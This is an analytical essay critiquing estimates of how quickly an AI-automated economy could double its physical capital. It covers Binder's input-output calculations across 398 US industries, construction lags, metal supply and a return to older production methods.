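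The factor of two to four is the weakest step. The estimate starts from a twofold gain from better workers and a threefold gain from better-run firms, then reduces the resulting sixfold gain because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the evidence on workers concerns output per person. When robots are plentiful, growth depends on output per machine, and a faster worker does not make a stamping press run faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a much smaller gain. It cites official US data in which plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more from the same inputs than average plants, and it assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.

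In their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar start from a single robot. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much by working day and night, and double that by matching highly productive workers, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. If the earnings were reinvested immediately, the doubling time would be three and a half months. On these figures alone, a robot at the bottom of their price range, $30,000, would bring the doubling time down to about one month, well under three.

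These figures leave out most of the cost of new factories. A robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because a factory's cost is normally spread over all the robots it makes in, say, ten years. An economy that doubled its factories every year would have to pay the whole cost within that year, which is ten times the usual charge. If doubling took two years, the charge would be five times the usual one, and each robot would earn money for 24 months instead of five. The note says this raises earnings sixfold, but 24 divided by five is 4.8. Income and cost still roughly match, so Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the extra cost of factories would stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years.

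They also expect steep penalties for building quickly. They say that doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, 50 times faster than the usual one to two years. That seems too pessimistic, since five months is only two to five times shorter than one to two years. These corrections give a doubling time of one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce it to a year or less by assuming that half of a robot's cost is pay for mental work, which AI would do almost for free. They give no source for that share, and factories would still cost money even if mental work became cheaper.

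Wages are also a poor guide to a robot's value in an economy full of robots. Employers pay welders well because welders are scarce and the workshops already have the equipment. In a country with millions of robots and too few workshops, another robot would have little to do. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this estimate than on the one based on factories.

The note is inconsistent about the overall doubling time its two estimates imply. The main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years". The longer figure may reflect the historical comparison with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which doubled about every two years when demand was high. But the same passage lists reasons to expect the shorter end of the range, such as human workers helping to build the robots and existing factories switching to making them.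 The note also uses one year to calculate how fast later doublings could become. One year is therefore the better summary of its estimate, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### The input-output calculation

Both estimates leave out much of the supply chain. A machine factory buys steel, electricity and transport from industries with their own capital, and those industries would have to grow too. Input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, can count them all. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

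Binder is the author of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he discusses with Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He uses the US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which let him separate 398 industries. For each industry he needs to know three things:

- what it uses up to produce a dollar of output, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel
- how much capital it needs for each dollar of yearly output, such as rolling mills, cranes and buildings
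- how much of that capital wears out each year

A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how these numbers determine a growth rate. One industry makes machines, and the other makes materials, which here include energy. Machines are the only capital, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
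| Machines needed as capital | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Machines that wear out each year | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year, which takes $40 of materials. The materials industry has to make $50 to supply this, because it uses $10 of its own output. The machine industry needs a stock of $100 of machines and the materials industry needs another $100, so the whole stock is $200. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 80/200, or 0.40 per year, and doubles in about 21 months.

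Looking only at the machine industry would overstate the growth rate. The industry adds $60 of value a year on $100 of capital, so after $10 of wear it seems able to grow at 0.50 per year. But the materials industry needs more capital for what it produces, which slows the growth of the whole economy. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from manufacturing has the same weakness, because it leaves out power stations and other capital-intensive suppliers.

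With 398 industries the arithmetic is the same, but it takes a computer. If every industry grows at the same rate g, and nobody consumes anything, the outputs must satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. A is a table of what the industries use up, D a table of what wears out, and B a table of the capital they need. The equation means that all output has to go into materials, replacements or new capital. Rearranging it gives

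(I − A − D)⁻¹B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The matrix on the left adds up all the capital that each industry needs, including the capital of its suppliers and of their suppliers. A list x that this matrix only scales up or down, without changing its proportions, is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. In the example with two industries, the largest eigenvalue is 2.5, so g is 1/2.5, or 0.40, as before.

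The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that, under conditions real economies meet, only the largest eigenvalue has an eigenvector in which every industry's output is positive. That eigenvalue gives the maximum growth rate, and its eigenvector gives the proportions the industries need to grow that fast.

### The results for the US economy

Binder's estimates depend on how many hours plants run and how much it costs to replace workers. The doubling times here are in years and assume that owners reinvest all output. They leave out construction time, which would lengthen all of them.

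| How intensively plants run | Free labour | Robots at $30,000, plus computing | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock with normal downtime, as in a wartime emergency | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| All 168 hours of the week with no downtime | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

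These figures include Binder's revision of 9 May 2026, which made robot and computing costs more realistic and moderately lowered the growth rates.

Running plants for longer speeds up growth because the same machines produce more. In the example with two industries, if machines ran for twice as many hours, $100 of machines would be enough to make $100 of new ones a year. If they still wore out at 10% a year, the growth rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, and the doubling time would fall from 21 months to about nine. Materials would not become cheaper, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however long the mill runs each day.

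Machines that run for longer may also wear out sooner. If wear in the example rose in proportion to use, the growth rate would be 0.80 rather than 0.90. Binder finds a smaller effect. His fastest growth rate, 1.38 per year, would fall by about 0.09, which would lengthen a six-month doubling time by less than two weeks. Buildings and pipelines decay mostly from age and weather rather than use. Part of official depreciation also reflects equipment going out of date, which would not happen if technology stood still.

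The hours in these estimates come from several official sources. For factories, Binder uses a Census Bureau survey in which managers report how much they could produce in normal conditions and in an emergency. The survey doesn't cover other industries, so he estimates the gain from the hours they work now. Construction companies, for example, work about 40 hours a week, so in the most extreme case each crane and excavator would do more than four times as much work.

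Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants at somewhere between the emergency level and the full 168 hours a week. Robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than people do, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. If robots cost $30,000, that range implies a doubling time of six and a half to ten and a half months. Doubling in three months requires a growth rate of 2.77 per year, which is 3.5 times the rate at the emergency level and more than twice the rate for plants that never stop.

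These are also maximum rates, not forecasts. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview with Moorhouse on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That is fair, because an input-output calculation shows how fast industries could grow if their owners put everything into growth, but doesn't estimate the chance that robots become good enough or that governments allow it.

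### Why the cost of robots matters so little

Counting the cost of the machines that replace workers, instead of assuming labour is free, adds only about a month to the doubling time. Most of a factory's capital is its building and equipment, which it would need whether people or robots did the work.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot works almost without a break and replaces about four full-time workers who each earn $70,000 a year, or about 10 cents of robot per dollar of yearly wages. Replacing any worker, in an office or on a factory floor, also takes computing power, which adds about 5 cents of data centre per dollar of wages. In US manufacturing, each dollar of yearly value added uses about $2.08 of plant. If half of that dollar goes on wages, replacing the workers takes about 7.5 cents of robots and data centres, less than 4% of the value of the plant.

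Binder's full calculation gives a somewhat larger effect. At current hours, the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate by about 8%, from 0.61 to 0.56 per year. The effect is larger because some industries depend more on labour than manufacturing does, and because data centres have running costs. He assumes they spend about 45% of their revenue on electricity, property and other services.

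Binder models a robot as a blend of existing products (40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment) made in a factory equipped like a car factory. This gives a reasonable idea of the robot's cost, but it assumes that suppliers can make special parts such as precision gearboxes as easily as ordinary ones.

Much higher costs would slow growth. In Binder's own results, a tenfold increase lengthens the doubling time at current hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although he wrote that even an increase of this size "would not impact the growth rate significantly". Similarly, in the example with two industries, adding 5 cents of robots per dollar of output lengthens the doubling time from 21 to 22 months, but adding 50 cents lengthens it to nearly 32.

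A tenfold increase is plausible, because a $300,000 robot that works day and night costs the same per hour of work as a $30,000 robot that does only a tenth as much because it is slow or often breaks down. The cost of computing is even less certain. Binder relies on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computation would match a human brain. At the central value, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of ten thousand, so a tenfold test doesn't reach the top of it. At a hundred times the central value, replacing each dollar of yearly wages would take $5 of data centre, and computing would become one of the largest parts of the capital stock.

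### Which industries would dominate

The maximum-growth economy consists mostly of industries that build and equip other industries. These are their shares of total output, with robots at $30,000.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
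| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries make up about 10% of US output today and would make up 62% at maximum growth. Machinery's share of the economy would have to grow 16-fold, while robots would be only 1.4% of output. A company that made robots much faster than this would soon have robots with no machines to operate.

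Construction comes first because buildings and other structures make up about half of the capital that industries need. To the $27 trillion of private plant, Binder adds $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public power utilities, because companies depend on this government-owned infrastructure. Including it is more cautious than counting only what companies own. Estimates based on manufacturing plant, like Davidson and Hadshar's, leave out this infrastructure entirely.

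Binder warns that the shares are in today's prices, which would change a lot. The shares are better evidence of which industries would have to expand most than of how large each would be.

### Whether metals would run short

Doubling the world's physical capital would take roughly as much metal as people have already mined, since most of that metal is still in use. Companies mine the best ore first, so each doubling would depend on poorer deposits. Binder assumes that mining costs rise in proportion to the amount of rock processed. If ore contains half as much copper, a mine must dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, and needs about twice as much equipment.

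These are his estimates of how much more mining capital each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew.

| Metal | Economy twice its current size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Aluminium | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth used in magnets | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

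Iron matters most because the maximum-growth economy depends on steel, and iron is abundant. The best iron ore is about 65% iron and even poor ore is about 30%, so moving from the best ore to poor ore would only roughly halve the iron content. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the earth's crust, and energy is the main cost of producing it.

Copper is the main worry because its ore is getting poorer. Typical ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Companies have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper so far. Mining that much again would bring the poorest ore in use down to about 0.37% copper, and an economy ten times the current size would bring it down to about 0.15%. Somewhere around 0.1%, copper stops forming separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out. Its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

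Before then, the effect on growth would be small. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost adds little to the cost of everything else. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital as now, the maximum growth rate at emergency hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 per year. The increases he considers realistic over the first several doublings, across all metals, would lower the rate by about 0.02 per year, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week. Manufacturers could also switch materials. Aluminium cables already carry most overhead power, and aluminium motors are about 1.3 times the size of copper ones.

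How long the metal lasts depends on how fast the economy grows. A tenfold expansion would take more than three years if the economy doubled every year, but ten months if it doubled every three months. At the faster rate, copper would become a problem within the first year, leaving engineers little time to redesign motors and wiring. These figures also leave out the time needed to open a mine. Metals are therefore a weak objection to yearly doubling and a somewhat stronger one to repeated three-month doublings. Oil would run short before any major metal.

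### Whether other countries give the same answer

US industry might be unusually good at reproducing itself, or US statistics might make it look that way. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation with free labour and current hours for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The international tables are coarser, with 45 industries compared with 398 in the US tables.

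Germany has the slowest maximum growth, with a doubling time of 1.8 years. The doubling time is 1.5 years in Italy, 1.4 in Japan, 1.3 in the United States and 1.0 in France. Binder excludes Ireland, at 0.6 years, because multinational companies report profits there that come from equipment in other countries, and the United Kingdom, at 0.8, because its capital figures look faulty. The other 16 countries average 1.3 years. Including the two excluded countries would have made growth look faster and so helped his case for rapid growth.

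This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a quirk of the US economy. But every country's result uses the same method, so comparing them cannot reveal an error they all share. Germany makes a lot of machinery, yet its doubling time is 40% longer than that of the US. Either German factories use more capital for what they produce, or the two countries' statisticians value capital differently, and the tables alone don't show which.

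China is missing from the analysis, although it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and would be a likely place for an industrial explosion to start. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that developing countries might grow faster because they use more workers and less machinery for the same output, but Binder could not find tables detailed enough to check. China could instead grow more slowly if years of heavy investment have left it with a lot of little-used capacity.

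In a comment on the third part of the series, an engineer reports that he once worked out how long a machine shop with human staff would take to produce a copy of itself, and also arrived at about a year. He then got this down to about five weeks, mostly by imagining machines a fifth of the normal size, which would be a new technology rather than today's. His one-year estimate supports Binder's without using national accounts, but it is crude and covers only a small part of an economy.

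### Dollar values and physical quantities

Machines reproduce by using steel and electricity, but Binder's tables are in dollars. It might seem that any change in prices would invalidate the results, and prices would change enormously if robots did all the work.

A change in prices alone does not affect the growth rate, however. Suppose the price of machines in the two-industry example doubled. The economy would then make $200 of machines a year and own $400 of them, of which $40 would wear out each year. The stock would still grow at 160/400, or 0.40 per year. The same is true with 398 industries, as long as each one sells a single product at a single price.

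Dollar figures can mislead because real industries sell many products. "Machinery" includes both simple pumps and the most elaborate machine tools. If fast growth required more of the elaborate ones, the average inputs per dollar of machinery would no longer match what the industry needed. Prices also include profits, which vary between products and don't depend on how much steel or machine time a product takes.

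A more serious problem is that Binder measures capital by its net value, which official statisticians calculate by subtracting depreciation. A 20-year-old factory building may count for half of what a new one would cost, even though it shelters just as much production. An economy that doubled every year would have hardly any old buildings, so it would have to pay full price for nearly all of its capital. If the equipment and buildings US companies use today are worth two-thirds of their price when new, a new economy would need 50% more capital for the same output. Fewer replacements in the early years would offset some of this, as would any old machines that produce less than new ones. Even so, the true doubling time could be several months longer than the calculated one.

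The capital figures also cover only equipment and structures. They omit companies' stocks of raw materials, spare parts and half-finished goods, which would have to grow too. This omission makes growth look a little too fast.

### Fixed recipes and broad averages

Binder assumes that each industry keeps using its 2017 mix of inputs, with robots in place of people. On balance, this assumption probably makes growth look too slow. Companies chose their current methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable machinery that saves labour. With cheap robots and very high returns on new capital, they would prefer simpler equipment that pays for itself sooner. Many current purchases, such as office buildings and payroll services, would also be pointless without people.

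Fixed recipes can also hide difficulties. The calculation assumes that an industry can grow to any size without becoming less efficient, except in the separate test for mining. It also assumes that a robot can take over any existing job and work at human speed. A factory that had to rearrange its whole production line for robots would need extra equipment that the 2017 figures don't include.

The effect of using broad averages is harder to judge. Binder has detailed purchase data for 398 industries but official capital figures for only about 70, so each small industry gets the same ratio of capital to output as the larger group it belongs to. In the model, for instance, a chip factory needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output as other electronics makers. If the products that matter most for growth need much more capital than the rest of their group, the calculated growth rate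 is too high.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports results for a coarser version of the model with 71 industries. The growth rate falls from 0.61 to 0.57 per year with free labour, and from 0.79 to 0.71 with robots at $30,000 and emergency hours. Binder considers the difference small and attributes it to the coarser grouping. But both versions use capital ratios for the same 70 or so groups, so the comparison only tests how much the detail on purchases matters. It doesn't test how growth would change if better data showed that a few essential products need far more capital than average.

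Imports raise a similar difficulty. The model assumes a closed economy, in which the United States makes everything for itself. When an American company buys a foreign bearing or chip, the model counts it as if an American factory had made it with typical American equipment. For goods that the United States hardly makes, there may be few American factories to provide production data.

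## Construction time, and how much faster known methods could go

The estimate that physical capital would double in about a year leaves out construction time. A factory under construction ties up steel, cement and machinery for months before it makes anything. Allowing for that delay, and for costlier mining and fuel, gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months. But today's production methods also include much that companies would not need without human staff. Binder estimates that leaner methods, all used at some time since 1947, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The fastest combination he calculates takes about 4.5 months.

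### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a piece of capital and that capital starting to produce. Companies can tolerate long lags today because money tied up in a half-built factory would not have earned much elsewhere. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a two-year lag costs about 10% of the capital at an interest rate of 5%. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same resources would have multiplied almost fivefold in two years if they had been put to productive use immediately.

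A model with only one industry shows how this limits growth. Suppose the only product is a machine that makes more machines. Each machine in service makes r new ones a year, but a new machine takes L years to start work. The machines that start today are the ones the economy made L years ago, when it had fewer machines. If the stock grows at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL), so

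g = r·e^(−gL)

To double every three months, the stock has to grow at a continuous rate of 2.77 per year. With no lag, r must also be 2.77. With a three-month lag, the machines that start work today came from a stock half the current size, so each machine has to be twice as productive, and r must be 5.5. With a six-month lag, the stock doubles twice during the wait, and r must be 11.

| Construction lag | r needed to double in a year | r needed to double in three months |
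|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 0.98 | 11 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 44 |

With a six-month lag, an economy that doubles every year needs machines about 40% more productive than it would without the lag, and one that doubles every three months needs machines four times as productive. The three-month case requires an r of 11, which means that a machine, once running, makes output worth its own cost in just over a month. Even then, three-quarters of all the machines ever made would not yet be running.

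Better machines also help less as the lag matters more. With a six-month lag and an r of 11, making every machine twice as productive would raise the growth rate by only 31% and cut the doubling time from three months to 2.3. Halving the lag instead would cut the doubling time slightly more, to 2.1 months.

### How long factories take to build

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites as an example of current best practice for a large industrial site. Most factories take one to two years. Chip plants usually take longer, and engineers then need more time to adjust the equipment until enough of the chips work. Suppliers can deliver standard machinery within weeks, but some specialised machines take over a year.

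The average lag is about half the building time, because builders commit materials gradually. In a six-month project, the concrete in the foundations sits unused for the full six months, while the last machine to arrive goes into use almost immediately. The average lag is therefore just under three months for a factory built as fast as Tesla's, and about six months for one that takes a year.

This rule of thumb slightly underestimates the r needed when growth is very fast, because resources committed at the start of a project could otherwise have multiplied the most during construction. If builders spend evenly over six months, doubling in three months requires an r of 6.0, where the rule gives 5.5. For a one-year project, it requires 15, where the rule gives 11.

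Part of the delay comes before construction starts. Home building responds quickly and strongly when central banks change interest rates, while investment in other structures responds much more weakly. In *The Effect of Monetary Policy on Residential and Structures Investment*, Edge attributes this difference to how long projects take to plan and complete. AI systems could presumably do the design work in days. Permits depend on governments, however, and in the fastest scenario Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory and administrative delay, which is more a political assumption than a technical one.

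*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night, with AI planning their deliveries, could build a factory in three to six months, for an average lag of two to three months. That seems reasonable for ordinary factories, since Tesla managed roughly six months with human crews.

Some steps would take time no matter how many robots a builder had. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction with water, and parts cast in advance need about two weeks to cure. The heat-resistant lining of a furnace also has to cure before anyone can fire up the furnace. Chemical plants have to condition their catalysts, the materials that speed up reactions. A silicon wafer currently takes about 90 days to go through an advanced chip plant, so engineers wait a long time to see whether a correction has worked.

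These limits matter most after the building is finished, when operators commission the plant by testing and adjusting it until it runs properly. Binder adds a separate delay for commissioning in 19 industries, including metals, mining, oil refining, chemicals, cement, chips and electric power. He assumes AI would cut this delay to about a third of its current length, but he leaves curing times unchanged.

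He also counts only the time suppliers spend making equipment and leaves out the time orders spend waiting. A buyer may wait several years for a large power transformer that takes only about three months to make. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for an economy in which every supplier has already expanded in step with demand, but too optimistic for the start of an industrial explosion, when many buyers would compete for the output of a few suppliers.

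### The doubling time with delays included

Binder first added delays to his input-output calculation by using one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. These are the resulting doubling times in months, with robots at $30,000 and plants running emergency hours, or around the clock with normal downtime.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
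|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 months | 12 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 months | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 18 |

Even if the average lag for structures were two years, which would mean four-year building projects, the doubling time would still be a year and a half. Delays of a few months matter about equally for structures and equipment, because each makes up roughly half of the capital in a fast-growing economy.

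*The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its main estimate on average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and assumes that mining and fuel supply need twice as much capital as now. The maximum growth rate is then 0.59 per year at emergency hours, which doubles capital in 14 months, or 0.95 if plants never stop, which doubles it in about nine. A six-month lag for structures corresponds to a building time of about a year, so the estimate does not depend on record-breaking construction.

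Here too, the delays slow growth by a larger percentage when growth is faster. They reduce the growth rate by 12% at current working hours, from 0.51 to 0.45 per year, and by 21% for plants that never stop, from 1.20 to 0.95 per year.

If owners consumed as much as a standard economic model of saving suggests, instead of reinvesting everything, growth would fall to 0.32 to 0.57 per year, and capital would double in 1.2 to 2.2 years. Competition might push saving higher. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one saved everything while the other saved half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

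Binder later repeated the calculation with a separate lag for each industry, based on how long builders and manufacturers take at their fastest. He also included shipping times and the days or weeks that goods spend in production. With construction as fast as he thinks AI could make it, the growth rate at emergency hours was 0.68 per year, compared with 0.79 if capital appeared instantly. The 0.68 rate gives a doubling time of almost exactly a year, which he uses as his starting point for asking how much improved methods could shorten it.

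### Removing what exists only for human staff

Companies buy many things only because they employ people. A mining company provides meals for its workers, rents offices for its managers, pays for payroll software and buys trucks with driver's cabs. In the third part of his series, Binder removes these purchases from the 2017 tables, first from what each industry uses up and then from the capital it owns.

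Binder removes offices, shops and hotels completely. He keeps warehouses, factory buildings and vehicles, but takes 10% off their cost for the toilets, changing rooms, parking spaces and cabs that robots would not need. Legal, accounting and consulting services are harder to divide. An automated company would still need audits and decisions about where to invest, but it would not need advice on employment law. Binder calls his split a crude estimate.

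These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year and shorten the doubling time from 12 months to about 9.5. Most of the savings come from office space, whether companies own or rent it.

This is the best supported of Binder's changes, because it doesn't depend on new equipment or on a guess about how engineers would respond to new prices. The flat 10% reduction is a guess, but it matters less than the savings on offices. Some of the savings would come late, because a company gains little from no longer needing an office block it has already built, unless it can use the building for something else. The savings would count in full only once most capital was new.

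### Running plants better and building them more cheaply

Binder's next change is better management. He assumes AI could close about a third of the gap between average plants and the best ones, because an earlier study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues linked roughly that share to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest of the gap reflects things like location, pricing and data errors. Closing a third of the gap would raise output in a typical manufacturing industry by about 12%. Binder assumes a gain of 10% outside manufacturing.

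The effect on growth depends on which inputs the better plants save. Once robots are cheap, a plant gains almost no advantage from needing fewer workers, but it gains a large one from needing less steel and fewer machines. Without direct evidence, Binder assumes that half of the gain comes from saving labour alone and half from saving every input equally.

That leaves a saving of about 6% on materials and capital. In the earlier two-industry example, reducing all inputs by 6% would raise the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.45 per year and shorten the doubling time from 21 months to a little over 18. Binder also finds a modest effect. The gain seems plausible because some companies already run their plants this well, but its size depends heavily on the assumed split.

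Building equipment that doesn't last as long could make a larger difference. Binder argues this in his series, and in his interview with Moorhouse he also discussed why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If an economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine is a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of that time, so the money spent on making it last would have been better spent on building another machine.

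Using a machine for a year costs roughly its price times the sum of its depreciation rate and the return its owner could earn elsewhere. Suppose a durable machine costs $100 and loses 5% of its value a year, while a flimsier one costs $70 and loses 10%. When other investments return 5%, the durable machine is cheaper to use, at $10 a year compared with $10.50. When they return 80%, the flimsier machine is cheaper, at $63 a year compared with $85.

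Engineers can do this only within physical limits. The weight of a building determines the size of its foundations, and a power cable has to be thick enough for its current. Binder therefore set a limit on how much cheaper each type of capital could become. At those limits, the change alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85 per year. About half of the increase would come from buildings and other structures, and less than a third from vehicles and machinery.

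Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the limits by listing the main components of each type of capital and judging how much they could be redesigned. Binder acknowledges that no measurements support the figures and is unsure whether engineers could achieve them. He thinks a uniform 10% saving on all capital is probably too cautious.

Structures contribute most of the gain, but recent prices are a reason for caution about them. In *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Choi and Lee (2026) found that structures have become more expensive in high-income countries while equipment has become cheaper. Robot crews would remove one expense, builders' wages, but companies have had good reason to look for cheaper ways to build and have not reversed the trend.

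Binder also assumes that machines run day and night, which would wear out cheap equipment quickly. A lightly built press that lasts five years on one shift a day might last less than two running continuously. Robots would then spend more of their time replacing machines, and each replacement would involve a wait.

### Using more robots and less machinery

Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage. At that price, companies could go back to simpler machines that need more labor. For instance, a workshop might replace an expensive automated line with ordinary machine tools and have robots carry parts between them.

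How far industries could make this switch depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how strongly companies change their mix of labour and machinery when relative prices change. If companies choose the cheapest mix, the amount of machinery per worker changes in proportion to

(price of labour / price of machinery)^σ

If σ is 0, companies cannot change their mix of labour and machinery, so cheaper labour does not let them use less machinery per worker. If σ is 1, they change the mix in full proportion to relative prices. The workers here are robots and the computers that run them. If σ is 0.5 and labour falls to 8% of its former price relative to machinery, companies would use 28% as much machinery per worker as before (0.08^0.5 ≈ 0.28).

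Binder applied this to nearly all of the 398 industries, again keeping every price consistent with the growth rate. Half of the industries more than halved the machinery and buildings they used per unit of output. Half also more than doubled their robots and computers.

He warns readers not to take the results too seriously. Economists estimate σ from how manufacturers respond to fairly small differences in wages, and he has to extrapolate from those estimates to a fall of 92%. If a factory hires a few more packers when wages drop by 5%, it doesn't follow that robots with hand tools could replace half of its plant. Some products, such as chips and jet engine parts, need precise machines whatever labour costs.

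The switch would also make growth more sensitive to the cost of robots, which matters little with today's methods. If robots and computers turned out to be expensive or slow, an economy that had doubled its use of them to save on machinery would lose more. Waiting would also reduce growth somewhat more than it did before the switch, because robots take time to make and deliver.

Together, Binder's four changes raise the growth rate to 1.28 per year with a moderate assumption about cheaper equipment, and to 1.41 with equipment at its engineering limits. At these rates, capital would double in about six to six and a half months. Most of the increase over today's methods comes from the three less certain changes, which add between 0.40 and 0.53. Removing offices and staff services adds the other 0.20.

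### Bringing back older methods

Historical data provide a more direct test of whether industry can work with less machinery. Binder used US input-output tables, which go back to 1947, to calculate how fast the economy of each period could have grown with free labour. This maximum growth rate more than halved between 1947 and 2017.

Binder attributes this to American industry replacing workers with machines over those decades, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. He contrasts a 1947 steel mill that employs 50 people with a modern one that employs five and needs far more machinery. The modern mill is cheaper when people do the work, but the old one would be the better choice if robots cost almost nothing.

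To see how much old methods could add, Binder treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as separate islands. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others to replace their workers. The islands can also trade products that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. Each island has to make everything else with the methods of its own year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter needs buildings put up with 1972 methods and the services of 1972 law firms. A computer searches for the combination of methods with the highest growth rate.

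Of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables, Binder judged that 97 make something comparable with at least some of the older years. He sorted them by how reliable the comparison is:

- The most reliable cases are products that he can measure in tonnes, kilowatt-hours or other physical units.
- Other products also have physical units, but their quality or design has changed.
- For the least reliable group, mostly machinery, he compares the value of sales after adjusting for inflation.

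The fastest-growing combination uses methods from the oldest years for much of the heavy industry and 1987 methods for most of the machinery. The 1972 methods contribute very little. If the islands trade only the most reliable products, and companies remove everything that exists for human staff, the growth rate is 1.12 per year and capital doubles in about seven and a half months. With all 97 industries, better management and cheaper equipment as well, the growth rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 per year and capital doubles in 4.9 to 4.5 months. This calculation leaves out the formula for substituting robots for machinery, because the older methods already include that change.

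The historical evidence is stronger than the formula in that real factories once worked this way, but it is weaker in other respects. Comparing steel from 1947 and 2017 by the tonne ignores quality, and a modern car or turbine may need a grade that the old mill could not make. Older plants also had few pollution controls, and their smoke would matter more if companies built thousands more like them.

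The 1947 figures may also understate how much capital industry needed, because Binder values capital after depreciation. American companies had invested little during the Depression, and the war restricted civilian building, so much of their plant in 1947 was old and valued at far less than it would have cost to build new.

Working hours raise a similar problem. Binder uses surveys of modern plants to estimate how much more the older ones could have produced in an emergency. If factories after the war were already running closer to their limits than modern ones are, his estimate overstates their spare capacity.

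Some of his restrictions have the opposite effect. Companies could probably mix old and new methods more freely than his islands do, for example by putting modern controls on a simple old furnace. The tables also show only each year's average plant, and some plants would have needed less capital than that.

### How close these methods come to three months

These results from Binder assume construction as fast as he thinks AI could make it, robots that cost $30,000 each, and plants running emergency hours.

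| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without offices and services for human staff | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus the most reliable older methods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| All four changes to today's methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 |
| Older methods in all 97 industries, plus three of the changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 |
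| Required for a three-month doubling | 2.77 | 3 |

Binder's central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months. The slower end has better support. A doubling time of seven to ten months rests mainly on removing offices and on products that he can compare by weight or energy. A doubling time below six months depends on unmeasured limits for cheap equipment, and on either stretching the estimates of σ or comparing old and new machinery by price. In his later essay for general readers, Binder says only that changing production methods would make growth "considerably faster".

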